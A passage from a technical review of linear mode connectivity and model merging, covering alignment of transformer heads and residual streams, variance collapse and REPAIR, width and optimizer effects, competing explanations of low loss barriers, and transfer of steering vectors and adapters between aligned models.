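Even this can't prove that the method finds the best alignment of two independent models. Tran and colleagues point out that there is generally no principled way to certify that a matching is optimal, which makes it hard to rule out linear mode connectivity by experiment. They did try every order of the heads in a small case, using Vision Transformers and BERT models with four heads per layer, where only the first attention layer differed between the two models. Of the 24 possible orders, the one their method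 chose ranked between 2.2 and 4.7 on average, with 1 being the best, and its barrier was very close to that of the best order. Trying every order is impractical for larger models, since a single layer with 12 heads has 479 million.

For real pairs, one can change the search method without changing which alignments it can reach. If the barrier falls, a better alignment existed than the one the earlier search found. Li and Shen's dual matching, for example, transforms both models. They prove that this adds no new alignments, yet it lowered the barrier for ViT-Base from 1.05 to 0.82. At least 0.23 of the original barrier was therefore due to the search, and some of the remaining 0.82 may be too.

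### Missing symmetries

A method that only reorders heads will pass the test above if the scrambling only reorders heads. The scrambling should therefore use every symmetry the architecture allows, including those inside heads. Using a transformation the architecture doesn't allow is easy to catch, because it changes B's loss.

Tran and colleagues measured the effect of ordering the heads well but ignoring the features inside them. They again varied only the first attention layer, and tested both absolute position encoding (which adds position information to the token vectors) and rotary encoding.

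| Alignment | Share of the unaligned loss barrier that remains |
|---|---|
| Heads reordered | 62% to 91% |
| Features inside heads also rotated | 10% to 16% |
| Features aligned with all allowed matrices | 7% to 12% |

Reordering the heads helps little if the features inside them are still misaligned. The rotations produce most of the improvement, and gradient descent over the larger set of matrices adds a little more.

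Heads can also be matched incorrectly because of differences that don't affect the output. Adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax, so Tran and colleagues subtract the mean of each row of the QK product before comparing heads. This leaves the attention weights exactly unchanged only if the mean of the entries is the same for every token's vector, as it is immediately after LayerNorm's centering.

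### Where connectivity breaks down

In the same paper, Tran and colleagues tested connectivity by reinitializing part of a model with random weights and training only that part while the rest stayed frozen. They did this with three random seeds and measured performance at 25 points between each pair of resulting models. They tested Vision Transformers on images, BERT on text classification, and GPT-2 and Llama models on language modeling.

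Replacing the first attention layer, all attention layers, or the first attention layer with its feed-forward sublayer reliably gave connected models, with one exception on ImageNet. Replacing the whole transformer gave connected models only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three larger text collections (WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word), a barrier remained for every head order and seed tried. The suggested explanation is that the loss landscape becomes too complex for linear connectivity as datasets and models grow.

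A symmetry that the matching method omits could also explain this. When most of the model is frozen, the frozen layers fix what each direction of the residual stream means, so the retrained parts must use the same directions. Replacing every layer removes much of this constraint, so the residual streams may differ by a rotation, and the matching method of Tran and colleagues doesn't rotate the stream.

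Results with a rotation make this explanation more plausible. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the learned matching of Theus and colleagues to small GPT-2 models and got straight-line barriers of 0.26 on Enwik8, 0.44 on WikiText-103 and 0.45 on One Billion Word. These barriers are about a tenth of those that Theus and colleagues measured for similar models without alignment. The comparison is indirect, because the models differ in size and learned matching also uses the loss.

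Tran and colleagues' abstract says that connectivity depends crucially on the position encoding, but their matching results show little sign of this. On CIFAR-10, for example, 8.7% of the loss barrier remained with absolute encoding and 9.2% with rotary encoding. Each percentage is relative to that encoding's own unaligned barrier, so the remaining barriers could still differ in size. They also conclude that encoder-only models, in which every token can attend to every other, consistently connect, while decoder-only language models may not. But the Vision Transformer, an encoder-only model, failed to connect on ImageNet when they replaced the whole model.

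### Activations that shrink

Averaging two units that only partly agree produces a weaker unit. Suppose a pair of matched units in the first layers of A and B have values a and b before the non-linear function, each with variance σ², and a correlation of ρ. The midpoint's unit has the value (a + b)/2, so its variance is

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4 = σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging two units keeps all of their variance if they match perfectly and half if they are uncorrelated. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.4 as a typical correlation for aligned image networks, which leaves 70% of the variance.

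The formula isn't exact for deeper layers, because their inputs have changed too, but the reductions in variance tend to compound. If every layer kept 70% of the variance, ten layers would keep less than 3%. Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse, and it matters because a unit whose value hardly varies can't help the network tell one image from another. In averaged VGG and ResNet-50 networks, they found that the variance in the last layers was less than a tenth of that in the original networks.

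REPAIR corrects this by giving each unit in the averaged network the mean and standard deviation it should have. If z is the unit's value, the corrected value is

s̄ · (z − mean(z)) / std(z) + m̄,

where m̄ and s̄ are the weighted averages of the original units' means and standard deviations. The method runs about 5,000 training examples through the network to measure z, then folds the correction into the weights. It requires no further training.

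| Accuracy at the midpoint, after alignment | Before REPAIR | After REPAIR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | under 1% | 56.5% |
| Wide ResNet-20 with batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| Wide ResNet-20 with LayerNorm, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |

REPAIR raised the merged ResNet-50's accuracy without changing the permutation, so the two networks were much better aligned than the original accuracy of under 1% suggested. REPAIR can therefore diagnose a barrier. However, Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected network no longer lies on the straight line between A and B, so a good result after REPAIR doesn't establish linear mode connectivity in the strict sense.

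The last two rows of the table show why normalization matters. After training, batch normalization uses fixed statistics, so it passes on any loss of variance. LayerNorm computes new statistics for every input, which keeps the shrinkage from building up. Jordan and colleagues use this difference to explain why earlier results seemed to conflict. Singh and Jaggi still had a large barrier between standard ResNets. Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between wide ResNets, but they had replaced batch normalization with LayerNorm.

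### When the biases take over

In *Vanishing Feature*, Qu and Horvath (2024) trace variance collapse to shrinkage in the part of the activations that depends on the input. They split a layer's output f(x) into f(x) − f(0), which carries information about x, and f(0), which comes from the biases. In averaged networks, the first part shrinks with depth until the biases dominate.

For example, suppose each layer of an eight-layer linear network multiplies whatever passes through it by 0.7. By the output, the input's contribution has shrunk to 0.7⁸, or about 6%, of its original size. A bias added in the seventh layer passes through only one more layer and keeps 70% of its size, so the network gives nearly the same output for every input.

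REPAIR strengthens the input-dependent part, but it also adds back the mean m̄, which is the same for every input. Qu and Horvath tested a version that rescales the activations without adding the mean, using a merge of two VGG16 networks that were each about 92% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Merge after activation matching | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 46.5% |
| REPAIR | 39.1% |
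| Rescaling without the shift | 84.7% |
| Rescaling, with the first 8 of 14 layers left unmerged | 92.4% |

The last merge slightly outperformed both originals, though it had 20% more weights and used 67% more computation than one network. Much of the damage in this case therefore comes from merging the early layers. But REPAIR remained the best correction for networks with residual connections and on ImageNet, so leaving out the shift isn't always better.

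### Does this happen in transformers?

These experiments merged plain layered networks, VGGs and ResNets, so applying their results to transformers is partly guesswork. There is good reason to expect a milder problem in transformers, because LayerNorm or RMSNorm resets the size of the vector that each sublayer reads, and residual connections carry early signals past later layers. Qu and Horvath found that features vanished much less in ResNets with LayerNorm, and that adding residual connections to linear networks generally improved merging.

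But normalization only controls the size of a token's whole vector. If a large part of the vector is the same for every token, RMSNorm enlarges that part along with the useful signal, so their ratio doesn't change. LayerNorm doesn't solve this either, because it subtracts the mean of one vector's entries rather than each entry's mean over many tokens.

Activations can also shrink inside a sublayer. A standard attention head does not normalize its queries and keys before softmax. If averaging shrinks both to 80% of their length, the scores shrink to 64%, and the head spreads its attention more evenly than either original would. Hidden activations in the feed-forward sublayer can likewise shrink before they reach the GELU.

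All this takes little compute to measure. The test is to run A, the aligned B and their midpoint on the same text and compare the variance of the hidden units, the attention scores and each sublayer's output to the residual stream. If the variances are clearly lower at the midpoint, the next step is to rescale its activations and measure the loss again. If the loss hardly changes, shrinkage probably isn't the main problem.

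Biases can't explain the remaining barrier in at least one case. Of all the pairs that Li and Shen tested, OLMo-7B has the highest barrier after dual matching, and its architecture has no biases.

### Width

If activations haven't shrunk, the networks may be too narrow. Wider networks have more units, which may make close matches easier to find. Entezari and colleagues found that the barrier between aligned networks fell with width, almost to zero for very wide networks on MNIST, but rose sharply with depth.

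The effect of depth seems to come largely from variance collapse. When Jordan and colleagues merged VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, the barrier rose with depth before REPAIR but was small and roughly constant afterwards. Even after REPAIR, doubling the width of ResNet-50 reduced the barrier on ImageNet from 20.1 to 12.9 percentage points. A ResNet-20 whose final layer was half as wide as the doubled ResNet-50's had almost no barrier on CIFAR-10, so harder datasets may need wider networks.

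*Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu, 2025) studies mathematically how width affects the barrier. It assumes a teacher-student setup, in which two-layer ReLU "student" networks of width m learn to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. As m grows, the barrier after permutation falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. For large m, it approaches zero at a rate of m^(−1/2).

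At this rate, halving the barrier requires about four times the width, regardless of how many inputs the network has. The bound from Entezari and colleagues for untrained networks is much less encouraging because it barely shrinks at practical widths.

Zhan and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate beyond some point abruptly changes how sparse the solutions are, which affects the barrier, so width isn't the only factor even in this simple setting. They report a similar trend in more complex architectures, but the theory doesn't cover attention, residual connections or deep networks. Because of the double descent, comparing only two widths could be misleading, as they might fall on the rising part of the curve.

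Li and Shen's results allow a rough check on transformers, because three pairs of their model sizes have the same number of layers but different widths.

| Model | Layers | Width of the stream | Barrier after dual matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 6 | 128 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 0.06 |
| ViT-Small | 12 | 384 | 1.11 |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 768 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.37 |
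| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 0.19 |

The wider model has the lower barrier in all three comparisons, so the lack of a clear trend across Pythia sizes may come partly from changes in depth. The evidence is weak because each size has only one pair of checkpoints, and the wider models also have more or larger heads and are better models to begin with. The very low figure for Pythia-70M is also misleadingly low, because the loss along its path dips well below the loss at the endpoints.

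A low barrier at great width doesn't prove that the alignment is good either, since some very wide networks connect without any permutation.

### Why OLMo-7B is harder to connect than Pythia-6.9B

Width can't explain the largest contrast in Li and Shen's results, because OLMo-7B and Pythia-6.9B have equally wide residual streams. The HF-1.8B and Pythia-1.4B pairs, which also match in depth and width, show a smaller gap in the same direction.

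| | Pythia-6.9B | OLMo-7B | Pythia-1.4B | HF-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| Width of the stream | 4,096 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Biases | yes | no | yes | no |
| Barrier before alignment | 3.74 | 8.10 | 5.91 | 7.50 |
| Barrier after dual matching | 0.18 | 1.53 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

The two Pythia-6.9B models were already much closer together than the two OLMo models before alignment. This would be expected if the Pythia models started from the same weights, as they probably did. Their training data also overlaps heavily.

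Different data alone doesn't seem to produce a barrier as high as OLMo's. The two HF-1.8B models were trained on very different text, yet their barrier is about a third of OLMo's. But they are also smaller than OLMo, which may account for some of the difference.

Training length may also matter. The second OLMo checkpoint has "2T" in its name, which presumably stands for two trillion training tokens, while each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion. The architectures differ in their biases, normalization and feed-forward width. Li and Shen trained the alignment for 20,000 steps on both pairs but used a lower learning rate for OLMo. It started at 0.00002, compared with 0.00003 for Pythia, and its final value was half of Pythia's. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of initialization, data, training length, architecture and the alignment search. Li and Shen attribute the gap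 to factors beyond scale, such as data, initialization and optimization, but their experiments don't separate them.

The search is the easiest of these to test. One can continue learning the OLMo alignment for longer, with a few different learning rates, and see whether the barrier keeps falling.

### AdamW and Muon

Models can also differ because they were trained with different optimizers. Zhang and colleagues compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer that makes the singular values of each weight update roughly equal. Weights trained with AdamW had a few unusually large singular values, while the singular values of weights trained with Muon were more even.

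Zhang and colleagues' theory covers two-layer ReLU networks that fit the training data exactly. With weight decay λ, AdamW converges to solutions whose weights are at most 1/λ in absolute value, and Muon converges to solutions whose weight matrices have singular values of at most 1/λ. They prove that, in a sufficiently wide network, all the exact-fit solutions within one optimizer's limit form a connected set. For Muon, a width of 4P is enough, where P is the number of distinct on-off patterns that a ReLU unit can produce across the training examples. P can be enormous for realistic data, and the connecting paths are generally curved.

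In very narrow networks, AdamW and Muon can end up in separate low-loss regions. Zhang and colleagues construct a problem for a network with two hidden units where every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution reaches a loss of at least ½. This proves that the choice of optimizer can create a real barrier, but not that it does so in transformers.

They also trained GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters from five seeds and aligned pairs with the learned matching of Theus and colleagues. They then measured the barrier along a straight line and along a path with one bend.

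| Loss barrier | Enwik8 | WikiText-103 | Stories | BookCorpus | One Billion Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AdamW models, straight | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Two Muon models, straight | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Two AdamW models, bent | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Two Muon models, bent | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The low barriers on the bent paths are not very surprising, because the bend is a third complete set of weights, which training adjusts to lower the loss along the path. This allows far more freedom than an alignment, which can't change what either model computes.

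The path between an AdamW model and a Muon model is also bent. In a somewhat larger model, the loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end and 3.48 at the Muon end, and did not exceed 3.55 at the five points reported in between. The singular values became steadily more even along the way. These losses show that a low-loss path exists, but not that averaging the two models would work. The straight-line barriers in the table are all for pairs trained with the same optimizer, so they don't show whether training the two models with different optimizers raises the barrier.

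Muon pairs had lower straight-line barriers on all five datasets. This is a little unexpected, because Ito and colleagues found that image networks with fewer large singular values were easier to align by their weights. Most of the differences are small, though, and Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer and dataset. Those settings could also affect the barrier.

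One could separate these factors by training small GPT-2-style models from several seeds, on two datasets and with both optimizers, while keeping the architecture and training length fixed. One would then align every pair with the same method and budget, and compare pairs that differ only by seed with pairs that also differ in data, optimizer or both.

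## What success or failure shows about function and representation

If an exact symmetry turns model B into model A, the two models compute the same function. The reverse does not follow, because two models can agree on every test example without having matching hidden units.

### Same outputs from different units

Let network A be ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), as in the first example of a failed merge. Let network B be ReLU(x + 1) − 1, with a second hidden unit that does nothing because all its weights are zero. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, both networks output x.

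| Input | A's hidden units | B's hidden units | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1 |

No permutation turns A's hidden values into B's. A rotation can't do it either, because rotations preserve lengths, and the lengths are 1, 0 and 1 in A but 0, 1 and 2 in B.

With B's units in the order shown, the midpoint computes

ReLU(x + ½) − ½ReLU(−x/2) − ½.

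This is right at 0 and 1 but gives −0.75 at −1, for a mean squared error of 0.021. That is the largest error on the path, since the network at λ misses the target at −1 by λ(1−λ). Swapping B's units raises the midpoint error to 0.69. A good matching method would choose the better order, and the barrier of 0.021 would look like a success. Yet A uses one unit for positive inputs and another for negative ones, while B uses a single unit for the whole range.

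The networks also compute different functions. For x below −1, A still outputs x while B outputs −1, so their outputs differ by 2 at x = −3. Measuring loss on only the original three inputs cannot reveal this difference.

Whether the two representations count as equivalent depends on which transformations one allows. The value of B's active unit equals A's first hidden value minus its second, plus 1, so an affine map takes A's representation to B's. No affine map goes the other way, because B's three points lie on a line and A's do not.

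Even when two models, A and B, compute the same function, we can't tell from the function alone which of their units correspond. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* proves this. Suppose a rule chose the matching between A and B from their functions alone. Reordering B's units leaves its function unchanged, so the rule would return the same matching. But the correct matching changes with the order of B's units, so no such rule exists, and any matching method has to use information from inside the models.

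### When activations average along with the weights

The best case for reading a low barrier as a sign of shared representations comes from Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*. They looked at the hidden layers of interpolated networks and found a property they call layerwise linear feature connectivity (LLFC). It holds if, in every layer, the activations of the network λA + (1−λ)B point in the same direction as

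λh_A + (1−λ)h_B,

where h_A and h_B are the activations of the two original networks on the same input. Averaging the weights then has the same effect as averaging the activations, up to a scale factor.

Zhou and colleagues tested perceptrons, VGG-16 and ResNets on image datasets, with λ at ¼, ½ and ¾. The pairs of networks either shared early training or were trained independently and aligned by permutation. Whenever a pair had linear mode connectivity, the cosine similarity between the two sides was close to 1 in nearly every layer. The activations of A and B were clearly less similar to each other, so the result can't be explained by the two networks being identical.

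To see why this happens, suppose the property holds for the inputs to some layer with weights W_A and W_B. Multiplying the averaged inputs by the averaged weights gives

λ²h_AW_A + (1−λ)²h_BW_B + λ(1−λ)(h_AW_B + h_BW_A).

The last bracket contains the cross terms, in which one network's weights act on the other's activations. Zhou and colleagues found that, in connected pairs, these terms add up to about the same as the networks' own terms:

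h_AW_B + h_BW_A = h_AW_A + h_BW_B.

They call this commutativity. Substituting it into the product leaves λh_AW_A + (1−λ)h_BW_B, the average of the two networks' inputs to the ReLU. If the ReLU of this average is also close to the average of the two ReLUs, a condition they call weak additivity, the property carries over to the next layer. Weak additivity holds exactly for a unit whose inputs to the ReLU have the same sign in both networks.

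Commutativity is the same as (h_A − h_B)(W_A − W_B) = 0, which helps explain why matching works. Activation matching shrinks the first factor and weight matching shrinks the second. The product can also be zero when neither factor is, if the weights differ only in directions where the activations agree, so LLFC is a weaker condition than representational equivalence.

If the merged network's output is a mixture of A's and B's outputs, it gives the correct label whenever both A and B do, so it can fail only where at least one of them fails. If A and B each have an error rate of at most ε, this guarantees only that the merged network's error rate is at most 2ε. For two networks that are each wrong 10% of the time, that limit is 20%.

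Li and Shen describe their transformations as aligning "functionally equivalent solutions", and conclude that resolving the symmetries lets large transformers connect along straight lines. A low barrier along such a line doesn't show that separately trained transformers converge on nearly the same weights, apart from symmetries, because it doesn't measure how close the weights are. That stronger claim has some support, since the transformations leave each model's function unchanged and cover only a small share of the directions in which the weights can vary. But in the image networks where weight matching worked best, it shortened the distance between the models by at most about a fifth.

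### Wide networks that connect without any alignment

A low barrier doesn't always mean that matching units have lined up, because very wide networks can connect even with their units in arbitrary order. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image networks from different seeds and averaged their weights without reordering the units. The merged network's accuracy rose with width until it came close to that of the originals.

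The loss did not recover by itself because the merged networks' output scores were too small, which made the softmax probabilities too even. Dividing all scores by one number, the temperature, corrects this without changing which class has the highest score. Ito and colleagues chose the temperature on 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the other 80%.

| Network and data | Width multiplier | Barrier, no permutation | Barrier, weight matching |
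|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 16 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

These are calibrated losses at the midpoint, averaged over three merges. Except on MNIST, weight matching gave a higher average barrier than merging without permutation, though the barriers varied a lot between merges. The networks merged without permutation were still 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals.

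Ito and colleagues also shuffled the units at random before merging, and accuracy stayed high. This adds little evidence, because the original order was already arbitrary.

For VGG-11 and ResNet-20, the batch normalization statistics were recomputed after averaging, so, as with REPAIR, the resulting network is no longer strictly on the straight line between A and B. The perceptrons have no batch normalization, so their averaged networks do lie on that line.

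Ito and colleagues argue that wide networks' insensitivity to weight changes can't fully explain why merging works. They moved a trained network in a random direction, as far as the distance between A and B, and found that with enough width this hardly affected its accuracy or loss. But if insensitivity were the whole explanation, the merged network would have a low loss even without adjusting the temperature. The hidden activations also changed differently under a random shift than they did between two trained networks.

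### Two computations in one network

Ito and colleagues' explanation uses the same product of averaged inputs and averaged weights, but treats the cross terms differently. They found that, in wide networks, each network's weights nearly cancel the other's activations:

h_AW_B ≈ 0 and h_BW_A ≈ 0.

They call this reciprocal orthogonality. The input layer is an exception, because both networks read the same image there.

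At the first layer, the averaged weights turn an input x into λxW_A + (1−λ)xW_B. If weak additivity holds, the activations after the ReLU are λh_A + (1−λ)h_B. Multiplying these by the next layer's averaged weights would normally produce four terms, but two of them vanish and leave

λ²h_AW_A + (1−λ)²h_BW_B.

The ReLU preserves these positive factors, and every further layer multiplies them by λ and 1−λ again. In a network without biases, the activations of the merged network at layer ℓ are therefore

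λ^ℓ h_A + (1−λ)^ℓ h_B.

This is layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity (LEWC). The formula needs a correction if the network has biases, which shrink less with depth.

The two-unit network shows how this works if it has room to spare. Give A four hidden units and let it use the first two to compute x, with the other two idle. Let B compute x with its last two units instead. Their active units never meet, so the midpoint contains both computations:

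¼x + ¼x = x/2.

This agrees with the formula for two layers. Doubling the output gives x, even without aligning the two networks. If B computed |x| instead, the midpoint would return (x + |x|)/4, which is half the average of the two outputs, so two different computations can run side by side.

At the midpoint between A and B, a network with L layers outputs scores that are 2^(1−L) times the average of A's and B's scores, which is what an ensemble would output. With four layers, scores of 4 and 0 for two classes would shrink to 0.5 and 0. The predicted class stays the same, but if it is correct, the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.47. Multiplying the scores by 8 returns the loss to 0.02, which is why the temperature matters.

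Spare width alone doesn't guarantee a low barrier. Ito and colleagues trained most of their networks with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that training doesn't keep large. In wide networks, the weight matrices then respond strongly to only a few directions, and most units have activations close to zero. Two such networks rarely use the same units. When the weight decay was 0.0001 instead of 0.003, reciprocal orthogonality no longer held and large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20.

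Weak additivity also holds more closely when few units receive a signal from both networks, because the ReLU of a sum equals the sum of the ReLUs when one input is zero. For random Gaussian inputs, the cosine similarity between these two quantities is about 0.93, and it was higher in the wide trained networks.

Reciprocal orthogonality and commutativity can't both hold, except in the unusual case where the two networks' signals cancel. This is because when the cross terms are zero, commutativity requires h_AW_A = −h_BW_B. As explanations for a low barrier, commutativity therefore requires the networks to be similar, while reciprocal orthogonality requires them not to interfere with each other.

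### Choosing an order that keeps the models apart

Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, turned the second explanation into a merging method. Their permutations do not pair similar units. For each hidden layer, they look for the order of B's units that minimizes the average of

‖h_BPW_A‖² + ‖h_APᵀW_B‖²,

where P is the permutation and W_A and W_B are the weights of the next layer. These are the squared lengths of the two cross terms. Reordering the next layer's units doesn't change either length, so the method can treat each layer separately.

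Each of these problems is harder than the assignment problems in ordinary matching, because how well one unit matches depends on where the others are placed. The method therefore improves a mixture of permutations step by step, then converts it to a single permutation. One version uses activations from a small sample of unlabeled images, and another uses only weights.

The table shows test accuracy, with all methods applied to the same pairs of networks. "Kept apart" is the version that uses activations.

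| Network and data | Originals | No permutation | Weight matching | Kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20 (16 times wider), CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| ResNet-20 (32 times wider), CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

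The VGG-11 has its standard width and the perceptrons have 512 units per layer, so merging doesn't always require very wide networks. In the MNIST row, the same two perceptrons merge well both when the units are ordered to match similar ones and when they are ordered to avoid interference. A low barrier is therefore compatible with two opposite accounts of how the models relate, and telling them apart requires looking inside the merged network.

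Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai also merged networks trained on different data. In one experiment, A had learned handwritten digits and B clothing. In two others, A and B had each learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. After permuting B, the method adds the two sets of weights instead of averaging them. If reciprocal orthogonality holds, this gives the sum of the two networks' output scores without shrinking them.

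The merged ResNet-20 reached 83.3% on the combined CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the original networks. In the other two experiments, the merged networks scored slightly below the ensemble but well above the other merging methods. Weight matching did worse than merging without permutation in all three experiments, which makes sense if there were few similar units to pair.

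The test is easier than it sounds because the merged network has five outputs for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and doesn't have to tell the two sets of classes apart. The first output, for example, is correct for both class 0 and class 5. The sum of two models is also not on the straight line between them, so these merges don't show linear mode connectivity. But they show that one set of weights can contain two different functions, which counts against taking a successful merge as proof that the original models had learned the same thing.

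### Would this work in transformers?

Neither study includes a transformer. All of their networks are perceptrons or convolutional networks trained on small image datasets, and Ito and colleagues leave transformers and language to future work.

In Li and Shen's experiments, accuracy on the path between the two unaligned ViT-Large models fell to chance, unlike accuracy between the very wide image networks. Adjusting the temperature couldn't help, because it never changes the predicted class. The models may have been too narrow, or their weight matrices may have responded to too many directions.

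Attention probably makes it harder to keep two computations separate. Suppose A's head attends mostly to the first of two tokens, with scores of 4 and 0, and the head in the same position in B attends mostly to the second, with scores of 0 and 4. Even if queries from one model don't interact with keys from the other, the merged head adds the two sets of scores before the softmax. Both tokens then get equal weight, so half the input to A's value matrix comes from a token that A's head gave almost no weight. A single softmax can't keep two attention patterns separate the way a ReLU layer can keep two computations separate when they use different units. The method might still work if the important heads of one model were in the same positions as nearly idle heads of the other.

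An alignment method could also reach such a solution by accident. A learned rotation of the residual stream is trained to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two models, and it can do so by either matching their features or separating them. Starting from weight matching makes it more likely that the features will match but doesn't guarantee it.

### Controls for a learned alignment

A successful learned alignment proves that a low-loss line connects a model equivalent to A with a model equivalent to B. Overfitting can't undermine this if the loss stays low on held-out data, because the transformations never change what A or B computes. The alignment is much weaker evidence about what the models have in common, because training chose its parameters to make the merged model perform well. For ViT-Base, about 1.5 million free parameters affect the merged model.

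**Held-out tasks.** The merged model should also be tested on tasks not used in the alignment, because the alignment may have adapted to the text used to train it, as seems to have happened with WikiText. Questions on which A and B disagree are especially useful. An ensemble of the two makes a definite prediction for each one, and checking whether the merged model agrees can reveal differences that average accuracy can hide.

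With a third model, C, one can learn alignments from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. If the alignments follow shared features, combining the first two should give nearly the same matches as the direct alignment from A to C. Agreement on many more units than the one per layer expected by chance would be informative, but only if each alignment is learned without using the others. If B and C are both aligned to A and the alignment from B to C is computed from those two, agreement is automatic.

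*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* points out that agreement around a cycle is necessary for a common set of coordinates, but doesn't show that the coordinates mean anything. For example, if we pair units by the size of their weights, the largest in A with the largest in B and so on, the pairings will agree perfectly across any number of models, but the paired units may have nothing else in common.

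**Hidden activations.** Comparing the midpoint's activations with the average of A's and B's looks like a natural test, but their cosine similarity at the midpoint can't separate the two explanations. Both LLFC and LEWC predict an equal mixture there, and differ only in its scale. They come apart elsewhere on the path:

| | Similar models (LLFC) | Separate models (LEWC) |
|---|---|---|
| B's activations through A's weights | Close to what A computes | Close to zero |
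| Mixture of A and B in layer 4 at λ = ½ | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Mixture of A and B in layer 4 at λ = ¾ | 3 to 1 | 81 to 1 |

The first row describes the clearest case of similar models, in which their activations nearly agree. It is also the most direct test, because it needs only the two original models after alignment. In a transformer, one would pass B's normalized residual stream through one of A's reading matrices and compare the result with that from A's own stream. The mixtures in the last row apply to plain networks without biases. A transformer's normalization and residual connections would change the numbers, so the first test is safer for transformers. Real pairs may well share some features but not others, which would place them between the two columns.

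As a control, researchers can also run the same alignment, with the same budget, on two models trained on different tasks. If the merged model performs about as well as one made from models trained on the same task, the alignment procedure can't be used as a test of shared representations.

### Does a barrier mean different mechanisms?

A barrier between unaligned models gives almost no information about their mechanisms. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* made a copy of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, with its residual coordinates reordered and some of their signs flipped. The copy computes the same function in the same way, yet the barrier between it and the original was 6.36. Undoing both changes removed the barrier, but undoing only the reordering left it at 6.47, so an incomplete alignment can make identical models look as different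 as no alignment does.

A barrier is more informative when the models' units are already in the same order. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied text classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. On each task, the classifiers fell into clusters. Loss stayed low along the straight line between two classifiers in the same cluster, but there were barriers between classifiers in different clusters. The clusters also behaved differently on test sentences designed for the purpose. For example, one acted as if it ignored word order, while another relied on rules of thumb about syntax. The classifiers scored similarly on ordinary test data, so the barriers revealed a difference that those scores did not show.

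This result depends on the models' common starting point, which makes it unlikely that a barrier comes from a difference in the order of units. For models with separate random starts, one must first rule out both that explanation and a failed search for a matching order.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, define a model's mechanisms by the input changes that don't affect its predictions. Two image classifiers have different mechanisms if, for example, one ignores the background and the other doesn't. They argue that a lack of linear connectivity implies different mechanisms. Zhou and colleagues cite the paper for the converse, that models with different mechanisms can't be linearly connected.

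These claims need separate tests. The first can only hold after accounting for symmetries, as the copies of TinyLlama show. The second is hard to accept as a general rule, because networks trained on different data can run side by side in one set of weights. It may still hold for models of ordinary width that overlap heavily, such as fine-tuned copies, where both models use the same units and the weights have no room to keep them separate.

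When a loss barrier remained between narrow image networks after permutation, Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that the search for a permutation had failed or that a symmetry other than permutation was involved. The barrier alone wouldn't have justified concluding that the networks had learned different things.

### Moving features from one model to another

A more direct test for shared representations is to take something that works inside A, translate it with the alignment, and see if it works inside B. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* does this with steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and LoRA adapters. A steering vector is a direction added to the residual stream to change a model's behavior, for instance to make its text more positive. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only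 a few of which are active at a time. A LoRA adapter is a compact update to the weights, trained for one task.

The paper starts with a control in which B is an exact copy of A with reordered coordinates and flipped signs. A LoRA adapter that classified the sentiment of film reviews with 94.5% accuracy scored 94.4% after the correct translation. With the right order but the wrong signs, it scored 52.3%, about the same as the model without an adapter. Steering vectors also kept their effects almost exactly in TinyLlama. So translation works when an exact symmetry relates the models, and the formulas are not to blame when it fails between independently trained models.

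The next pair is Qwen2.5-1.5B and a version of it trained further on mathematics, so the two share their starting weights, as fine-tuned copies do. The paper compares keeping the original coordinates with two translations fitted to the models' activations.

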